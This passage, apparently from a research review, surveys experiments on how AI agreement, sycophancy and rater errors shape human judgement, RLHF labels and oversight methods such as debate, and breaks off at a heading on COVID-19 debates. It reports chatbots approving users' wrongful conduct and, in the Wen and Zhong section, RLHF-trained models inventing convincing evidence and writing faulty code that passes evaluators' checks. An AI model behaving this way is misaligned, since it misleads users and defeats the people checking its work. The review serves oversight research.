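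The people who kept their diagnosis provide better evidence of bias. If Nadia starts out 80% confident, she should lose more confidence when the AI contradicts her (21 points) than she gains when it agrees (15 points). Yet these participants lost only 0.36 points on the seven-point scale, compared with an average gain of 0.96 when the AI agreed. But they were probably the people who trusted the AI least. If Nadia thinks the AI is right only half the time, a contradiction should lower her confidence from 60% to 50%, and agreement should raise it to 75%. Some of the imbalance is therefore reasonable, and some may come from comparing sceptics with everyone the AI agreed with.

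The experiment can't establish whether people showed confirmation bias, deference or both, because the researchers didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was or collect confidence as a probability. They also didn't score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so the 45.7% rate of switching could be too high or too low. A 2020 experiment by Kappes and colleagues, which they cite, gives clearer evidence. Participants could change a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's. They took account of the strength of the partner's opinion when it agreed with theirs, but not when it disagreed. A Bayesian would use the strength of the opinion in both cases.

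### Whether the extra confidence is justified

Researchers can use questions with known answers to check whether people's confidence rises more than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people yes-or-no reasoning questions and asked how likely their answers were to be right. Participants then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all models from 2024, and could revise their own.

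Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by roughly 6 points, but it raised their confidence by more. They had overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points at the start, and this error grew by another 4.2 points. When they also saw how confident the model was, the error grew by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy. The models were far more overconfident than the participants, so people who trusted the stated confidence became more overconfident themselves.

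These changes came from people who were unsure at the start. Those with above-average confidence, whom Sun and colleagues call "immovable", became neither more accurate nor less overconfident. Their resistance may be partly sensible. In an earlier round, people who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were right on about two thirds of the questions. Someone who is right more often than the model has little reason to adopt its answer, although its disagreement should leave them less than certain.

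### When the AI repeats a person's mistake

An AI's agreement does the most harm when both it and the person are wrong, which is known as false confirmation. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for it among 28 people who work with pathology samples, most of them pathologists with at least 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with help from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images.

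The researchers selected cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than 5 percentage points. They then calculated how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate each contributed to the final one.

| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI within 15 points of the expert and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
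| AI more than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have relied more on the AI when it repeated their own error, and they felt surer of the result. However, the researchers' selection of cases probably exaggerates the difference. They counted a case of agreement only if the final estimate was still wrong in the same direction as the AI's, which left out experts who no longer made the shared error, and they applied no such filter to the other cases. It is also hard to tell which of two estimates a person followed when the two are close. A simpler measure of how far the experts moved towards the AI differed much less, at 0.55 in the cases of agreement and 0.49 in the others. The higher confidence may partly reflect easier images, on which the experts' and the AI's estimates would tend to be closer.

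Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which Rosbach and colleagues expected to worsen confirmation bias. Instead, hurried experts relied more on the AI overall, and how close its answer was to their first estimate mattered somewhat less. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure tend to follow an AI whatever it recommends.

How much an AI's agreement should raise Nadia's confidence depends on whether its errors are independent of hers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, she is 70% sure of hers, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI's agreement should raise her confidence to about 90%. If the AI learned from people like her and only repeats what they would say, she should stay at 70%. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more often with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally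 accurate one that made other kinds of errors. People therefore seem more inclined to accept an AI's answer when its agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Trusting the AI because it agrees

People may also judge a whole AI system by whether it agrees with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students a mock AI that assessed patients. Participants trusted the AI's recommendation more and accepted it more readily when it matched their first diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

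Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but some of it is good reasoning. If Nadia is 90% sure of one of two answers and the AI is right 80% of the time, then when the AI contradicts her, there is only a 31% chance that it is right. She has reason to doubt it, and a real expert has more reason than a novice.

She goes wrong if she then remembers the disagreement as a definite error by the AI. There was a 31% chance that the AI was right, so she should count it as about two thirds of an error. If she counts every disagreement as a whole error and every agreement as a success, her estimate of the AI's accuracy only measures how often it agrees with her. She will then count it as an error whenever an AI that knows more than she does corrects her.

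Using an AI interactively may not weaken such beliefs. Preliminary results in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) showed strong confirmation bias in people's overall beliefs, and neither working with an AI nor receiving advice on how to prompt it made a significant difference.

### One conversation with a flattering AI

In the experiments so far, the AI agreed with people because of a script or by coincidence, but chatbots tend to agree with users even without a script. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these posters to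 be in the wrong, but the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a forum dispute in which readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

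The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" author (801 people) | Chat about a real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
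| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the chat experiment, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters, compared with 50% for those who had received approval.

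These numbers compare people who received approving replies with people who received disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took a neutral reply as approval. So we can't tell from the experiments how much of the difference came from approval making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. In the real disputes, some participants may well have been right, so becoming surer was not necessarily a mistake.

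In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but sycophancy changed their opinion of the dispute about as much as when they thought a human had written it. Jones and colleagues similarly found that students who rated an assistant as unreliable still took its advice.

### Why a user's rating is weak evidence of quality

In the imagined disputes, participants rated the approving reply as better even though its verdict was wrong by the forum's standard. A developer who chose between the two advisers using participants' ratings would choose the one that misled people. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

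People who aren't vain can also give such ratings. If Nadia is 80% sure she was in the right, then as far as she can tell, a reply that agrees with her has an 80% chance of being correct and one that disagrees has a 20% chance. Her honest rating will favour agreement, so much of what the developer learns from it is the opinion she held before reading the reply. Such ratings still help the developer where users are mostly right, but not where they share a mistake. A rater who looks up the answer first can judge the reply by something besides her own opinion.

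Ratings may also measure something other than accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose among AI response styles. A majority preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice. A thumbs-up from one of these users records a real benefit, but training a reward model on it doesn't separate feeling understood from getting good advice.

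More flattery does not always lead to higher ratings, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated the baseline chatbot higher for trust (4.26) and satisfaction (4.41) than a version with an objective persona (3.73 and 3.76). They also rated it higher on both measures than the most sycophantic version. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. When the chatbot changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them, they became suspicious. When it changed its opinion in a neutral tone, they often found it more authentic. Users may therefore find sycophancy harder to notice if developers remove the compliments but keep the agreement.

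In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy raised quality ratings by less than one point on a seven-point scale. But in the mathematical models of RLHF, strong optimisation magnifies even a mild preference for agreement.

### From people to an AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained an AI on people's slightly biased answers, then gave the AI's answers to other people. The experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people looked at groups of twelve faces for half a second and decided whether each group was sad or happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but people judged 53% of them to be sad. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65% of new groups as sad.

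The network amplified the bias because the raters' answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and switched just enough of them to make 53% sad, it classified 53% of new groups as sad. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them sad, it classified every group as sad. If the faces don't predict the label, the network will be right most often by always giving the more common one. Raters' random errors therefore don't always cancel out, and can make a small shared bias much larger in a network that has to choose one label.

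The people who supplied the labels lost most of their bias with practice, calling 57% of groups sad in the first quarter of the task and 52% in the rest. The network learned from both their early and later answers, and its bias was larger than theirs had been even in the first quarter.

New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The share of groups they called sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from about 50% at first to 61% in the last of six blocks. To separate the effect of the AI's answers from the effect of the label "AI", the researchers showed other participants answers from people, or described AI answers as human and human answers as AI.

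| Real source of the answers | Source that participants believed | How often they changed their answer after a disagreement | Increase in "sad" answers over their own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants gave way to other people's answers 11% of the time, but 32% of the time when the same answers were labelled as an AI's. This is clearer evidence of deference than the self-diagnosis experiment offers, because only the label differed. The AI didn't deserve much deference, since it was right on 66% of groups, compared with 63% for the people who had trained it, though participants had no easy way to know this.

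In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. They always answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate, so they couldn't copy it. Their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points after they worked with an algorithm that overestimated the share by 25 points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm. Their overestimate averaged 5 points and grew as they went on. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The researchers measured equally large effects from the two algorithms, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore not notice that they have learned a bias, which makes it harder to correct.

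Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one round of it and didn't train a second AI on data from the people the first had biased. They also point out that learning from a biased AI can be rational if a person has reason to think it is better at the task.

### When the AI is no longer there

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop getting its advice. They asked 169 psychology students to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. Students learned a simple rule, for example, that an image with more dark cells than light was positive. A simulated AI advised half of the students. It was right on 50 of the 60 images, but always wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light. Students with its help misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten images,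 compared with 0.7 for students without it.

In a second experiment, with 199 people, half had the AI's help classifying 60 images, and then everyone classified 25 images alone. Those who had used the AI kept making its errors. According to Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, 80% of participants in one of the experiments had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing errors was not enough to keep people from learning the bias.

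Deference can explain why people follow an AI's label while it is on the screen, but not why they make the same error after it is gone. They may have learned a new rule. If an AI that is usually right always labels images with 40% dark cells as positive, a student might conclude that an image can be positive without a majority of dark cells. Removing the AI wouldn't correct that conclusion. Someone would have to show the student the right answers for those images.

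The participants weren't clinicians and the disease was invented, which limits what the results mean for medicine. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions, apparently without meaning to. In the paper's new experiments, warnings about errors reduced the bias that people picked up, but people who had used the AI with a warning still made more mistakes than people who had worked alone throughout.

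### Effects over weeks

Most of these experiments took place in a single session, so they can't show how long the effects last. A test with 25 images shows that a bias can persist after the AI's advice stops, but it may fade by the following week. Glickman and Sharot also leave this question open.

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to make amends, but didn't check whether they did. After such a conversation, Nadia might talk to a friend who takes the other side, or hear from the person she quarrelled with, and either could undo the effect of the flattery within a day. She might also go back to the chatbot and ask what it thinks of her friend's opinion. Researchers decide which AI a person talks to in the laboratory and when the conversation ends, but elsewhere people who enjoy agreement can keep choosing an AI that agrees with them. Batista and Griffiths argue that such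 an AI can then leave out facts that would have surprised them.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed a sample that matched the US population for three weeks, as part of five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end, people who used a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. If people talk less to friends who might disagree with them, they lose a source of correction, and a single-session experiment can't detect that loss. Researchers would have to ask the same people about the same belief several times, and then show them evidence against it, to learn whether three weeks of agreement also makes a mistaken belief harder to change.

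## Experiments on people who check and rate AI answers

Users often accept an AI's answer without checking it because they have other things to do. Raters should be more likely to catch mistakes, since their job is to judge the answer. To test this, experimenters ask people to check AI outputs that contain known errors and count the errors they catch.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

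In the most thorough of these experiments, which Recchia and colleagues describe in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants went through three steps:

1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
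2. They read an answer with reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then gave a new estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time, but not always.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, if the answer depended on a Lojban word for "cry", one of the six might be a suggestion to look up that word.

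After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened among the 39 people in a second wave, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The research questions didn't help people choose the right answer. Those who had them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave, people who had the questions did slightly worse.

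Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. One whose final answer was wrong wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

The guidance was poor. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% for the suggestions it had marked as high priority. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what good guidance could do. Compared with people who had no guidance, those who had it moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right but just as far when it was wrong, so the guidance made them more cautious only about correct answers.

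### Whether the extra confidence was a bias

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. They suggest that people became surer of GPT-4's answer whenever they found support for any part of its reasoning.

Some deference was reasonable, however, because participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right. Anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%, slightly more than either group did. Participants also distinguished somewhat between right and wrong answers. By the end of their research, they had raised the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

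Finding no objection to an answer is some evidence that it is right. Suppose Nadia is 75% sure that GPT-4's answer is right. Her research has a 30% chance of turning up an objection if the answer is wrong, and a 5% chance if it is right. Finding no objection should raise her confidence to 80%, and finding one should lower it to 33%. So she can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer. But averaged over all the wrong answers she checks, her confidence should fall from 75% to 66%. Someone who knows how strong each piece of evidence is will, on average, move towards the truth.

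When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' estimates moved away from the truth on average during their research. Reasonable deference doesn't easily explain this, unless participants hadn't fully accounted for GPT-4's answer by their second estimate. Confirmation bias is one possible cause, but participants may instead have overestimated how likely 20 minutes of research was to expose a mistake in surgery or evidence law. With only twelve wrong answers, misleading web pages about a few of those questions could also have affected the average.

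If people missed objections and then treated the lack of objections as support, more research of the same kind could keep making them surer of a wrong answer, as in Rabin and Schrag's model.

The longer version of *Confirmation bias* reports that ten other people answered the questions by online research alone. They also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that seeing GPT-4's answer made people more accurate.

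People can still use a second opinion to judge when to be confident, as long as its errors are largely independent of theirs. But a person who reads GPT-4's answer before doing any research loses some of this benefit, because her own conclusion is no longer independent of that answer.

### Scoring well without catching errors

These results are more discouraging than those of an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, who found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. The finding encouraged researchers working on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman and colleagues thought participants did well partly because they cross-examined the model.

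Recchia and colleagues doubted this after reanalysing the transcripts. On questions from academic and professional exams, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. People who sent no messages did best. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

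People can score well without checking the model's answers if they answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Suppose Nadia takes a test with four options per question. She knows 30% of the answers and guesses the others, so she scores about 48% on her own. The model answers 60% of the questions correctly, both overall and among those she doesn't know. If she defers to it on the ones she doesn't know, the pair scores 72% without her checking any of its answers. Once a newer model can correctly answer every question Nadia can, she adds nothing to its score.

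The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. The explanation also doesn't cover Bowman and colleagues' other task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. They couldn't have known the answers in advance, yet they still did better with the model than the model did alone. Conversation length made no detectable difference.

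In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each from the same four subjects and let them chat freely with GPT-3.5. Participants were right 55% of the time before chatting. Those given only the chat reached 69%, below the 75% the model scored by itself.

In 72 conversations, participants answered correctly even though the model had got the question wrong beforehand. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. A rater who relies on contradictions will miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

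### When correcting an error takes work

In many labelling projects, an AI suggests a label and a person approves or corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what affects the person's judgement. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, presented as an AI's reading of the table, and participants decided whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored people on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

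The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of 75 pence by finishing in the top tenth.

The extra work of supplying the correct figure made people reject fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people who didn't have to supply the correct figure, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

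Missed errors may do more harm in a set of labels than these scores imply, because raters who see the same wrong suggestion are likely to accept it, whereas the mistakes they make on their own are more varied. Beck and colleagues cite research by Fort and Sagot, who found that errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's labels than when they labelled from scratch. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, so that the effort of correcting an error doesn't affect whether people flag it.

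### Sceptics, enthusiasts and hard errors

A little under half of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation, most of them a week or more before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall.

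The sceptics' advantage may not hold in general, because the AI was wrong on four of the seven scored tables. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 55% and wrongly rejects 20%. On this test, the sceptic would score 70% and the enthusiast 66%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the sceptic would still score 70%, but the enthusiast would score 79%. A developer might still prefer the sceptic if missed errors did more harm than false alarms. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

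Seeing three wrong figures first made no measurable difference to how people judged the next seven. In Rabin and Schrag's model, early errors should have made them more suspicious. But people can learn from an early error only if they notice it, and Jones and colleagues found that students learned little from an assistant's record unless they saw the correct answers. Ten tables may also be too few for a first impression to matter much.

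Participants missed many of the errors more because they lacked knowledge than because they trusted the AI. They caught 82% of figures with slips such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules for what to count, because recognising these errors required understanding the rules. The bonus had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was small and most people had no chance of winning it, or perhaps because people couldn't use knowledge they didn't have, even when offered money.

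### What correcting an AI does to trust in it

Correcting outputs can also affect what a person thinks of the whole system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people the results of a simulated face detector in three rounds of 30 photographs. Half only said whether each result was right. The other half also fixed the errors, by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces, and believed the detector was learning from their corrections.

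For some people in each half, the detector's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last. For others it fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

People who made corrections thought the detector was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it improved, even though participants generally noticed when accuracy rose. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust scores. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors more easily after working to fix them, and that they may also have resented the work.

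The people who made corrections also believed that the detector was learning, so either the correcting or the belief could have lowered their trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested the two separately, comparing 107 people who used a detector whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Believing that it was learning made no detectable difference. People who made corrections were more likely to say that the detector had got worse, but their estimates of its accuracy were only marginally lower (p = 0.050) and their trust was not significantly lower.

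The researchers still conclude that correcting objective errors lowers trust even when a system improves, but the evidence about an improving system comes only from the 2020 experiment. The newer experiment isn't an independent confirmation because it reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups.

In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants replaced these words with ones they thought more relevant, a partly subjective judgment. Doing so had no measurable effect on trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think people feel they are shaping a system when they give opinions and cleaning up after it when they fix plain mistakes. But the listed words also explained the system's choices, unlike the boxes around faces, and this may be why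 the results differed.

On average, participants also thought the face detector was getting worse and the text sorter was getting better, though both were right 80% of the time throughout. People can therefore come to trust a system too little or too much even when its accuracy hasn't changed.

### When training rewards what raters miss

RLHF can teach a model to make errors that raters tend to miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two models that were small by 2023 standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five freelancers with experience of close reading had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to evaluate each program.

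For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This imitated the students, who usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests of their own.

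| Task and reward | Change in how often evaluators approved the output | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

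The models barely became more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier.

The trained models got better at getting past the evaluators' checks. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for actually being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward was therefore the cause, not RLHF's method of optimisation.

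Current models are far more capable, so these percentages don't describe them. The experiment still shows that raters can endorse more and more errors without trusting the AI more or holding any fixed belief about it, if they check in a predictable way. Where a computer can check the full answer, a developer can avoid this problem by rewarding correctness directly.

### Why more raters may not help

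Developers often collect several judgements of the same answer and go with the majority. Suppose three raters judge whether an answer is correct, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The majority errs 21.6% of the time. But if the raters all make the same errors, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken rule, the majority errs 30% of the time, the same rate as a single rater.

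Real raters probably fall in between. In the middle column of the next table, all raters are wrong on the same 20% of questions, and each is independently wrong on one in eight of the others, so each rater is again wrong 30% of the time overall.

| Number of raters | Majority's error rate if errors are independent | If raters share some errors | If raters share all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
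| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 30% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 20.1% | 30% |

When raters share some of their errors, adding more raters lowers the error rate towards 20% but never below it. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal this problem, because three raters with independent errors all agree on only 37% of questions, while three who share all their errors agree on every question. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would think the worst of these three sets of labels was the best.

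Raters could share errors because they see the same AI suggestion or lack the same knowledge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose stressful working conditions as another possible cause. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort.

If raters make a fifth of their comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, even if each rater judges independently. A majority vote can sometimes hide such a small shift, but a reward model learns from the percentages, so it would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher. Testing the reward model on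 new labels from the same raters won't expose the bias, because those labels contain it too.

### Auditing the raters' conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, without data showing that it happens, and propose an audit to look for signs of it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and nobody has shown that it applies to raters who compare AI answers.

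The auditor would give a model 200 prompts, split equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. If raters' strain had shaped the model, it should give quick, unconditional comfort on the distressing prompts and behave normally on the neutral ones. A model that had simply learned to sound friendly should be warmer on all four kinds of prompt.

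Finding this pattern wouldn't prove that strain caused it, since a company might deliberately train a model to comfort people in distress. Records of each rater's choices would be better evidence. A developer could use them to check whether a rater's choices drift during a long session or after a run of distressing prompts, while allowing for changes in topic and instructions. Outside researchers usually don't have these records.

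### Repairing stored labels

A developer can find unreliable raters by mixing in check items, which are questions with known answers. Honeycutt and colleagues used participants' judgements of the face detector as check items. They excluded anyone who scored below 75% on either the detector's correct results or its errors, which removed 4 of 157 people. Scoring the two separately matters because a rater who approves everything can still get a good overall score.

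A short check can easily pass a poor rater. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 items right, but only about a 16% chance of getting at least 75 of 100. The items also need to be hard enough. In the emissions experiment, a check of confused digits would have passed many people who couldn't recognise a figure that broke the rules. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading planted items throughout a task, which would also show whether raters become less careful over time.

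A developer can use the results to give better raters more influence. If there are two equally likely answers and raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first rater should therefore outvote five of the second, whose weights add up to 2.03. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight. Weighting doesn't help with errors that everyone shares. It can make them worse if the answers to the check items contain the same mistake, because the raters who repeat it then get the most weight. Choosing raters with varied attitudes to AI, as Beck and colleagues recommend, may make their errors less alike.

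Relabelling can fix shared errors if the new judges have more time or knowledge than the first ones. In Wen and colleagues' passage task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while the misled evaluators had three minutes. Given Recchia and colleagues' results, it also seems wise for the new judges to reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's argument or the earlier label.

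Few developers can afford to relabel everything, but experts can recheck a random sample. This can catch errors that all the first raters made, which would be missed by rechecking only the labels they disagreed on. If experts recheck 1,000 of 100,000 labels and find that 12% are wrong, the true error rate is probably within about two percentage points of that. They can then see whether the errors cluster in one subject, period or group of raters, and relabel more there. A developer that can measure a bias but can't relabel the data may be able to correct the reward instead, as Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy.

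Correcting a label doesn't change a model already trained on it. If someone at the company looks up the museum's opening hours and reverses Nadia's thumbs-up, the assistant may keep saying the museum is open on Mondays until the developer retrains the reward model on the corrected label and then uses that reward model to retrain the assistant.

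## Experiments that show evaluators both sides of a question

Relabelling corrects raters' mistakes afterwards. Researchers have also tried to prevent these mistakes by having a second AI argue against the first. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people read only GPT-4's side and had to find its faults themselves. When two AIs argue for opposite answers, each can strengthen its case by pointing out the other's errors.

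### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. Versions differ, but a typical session has five steps:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, picks one and says how confident she is.
2. The researchers assign one answer to each of two AIs, usually copies of the same model.
3. Each AI argues for its answer. In some versions, the judge can then question either of them.
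4. The AIs reply to each other, and to any questions, for two more rounds.
5. The judge picks an answer again and gives her new confidence.

In consultancy, researchers assign a single AI an answer to argue for, which is wrong about half the time, and a judge questions the AI. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the experiment that introduced this format as a baseline for debate. His team hired half of New York University's debating team to argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and were better calibrated. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AIs argued instead, and human judges outperformed AI judges in every format.

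Those judges lacked information, but had no particular reason to start with a false belief.

### Why a second argument might correct a mistaken judge

Suppose arguments for true answers are on average one standard deviation stronger than arguments for false ones. An evaluator who has no opinion and compares two opposing arguments will be right 76% of the time, because that is how often the argument for the true answer is stronger. If she hears only one argument, she has to decide whether it is strong enough to believe, and she will be right 69% of the time.

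Showing both sides helps more when the evaluator starts out wrong. If she is 70% sure of the false answer and follows Bayes' rule, she ends up with the right answer 36% of the time after seeing a single argument and 54% of the time after seeing two opposing arguments.

Neither format helps if false arguments are as strong as true ones. Nadia also has to give the opposing side a fair hearing, and Irving and Askell worried that a judge with strong confirmation bias would not.

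### Debates about COVID-19

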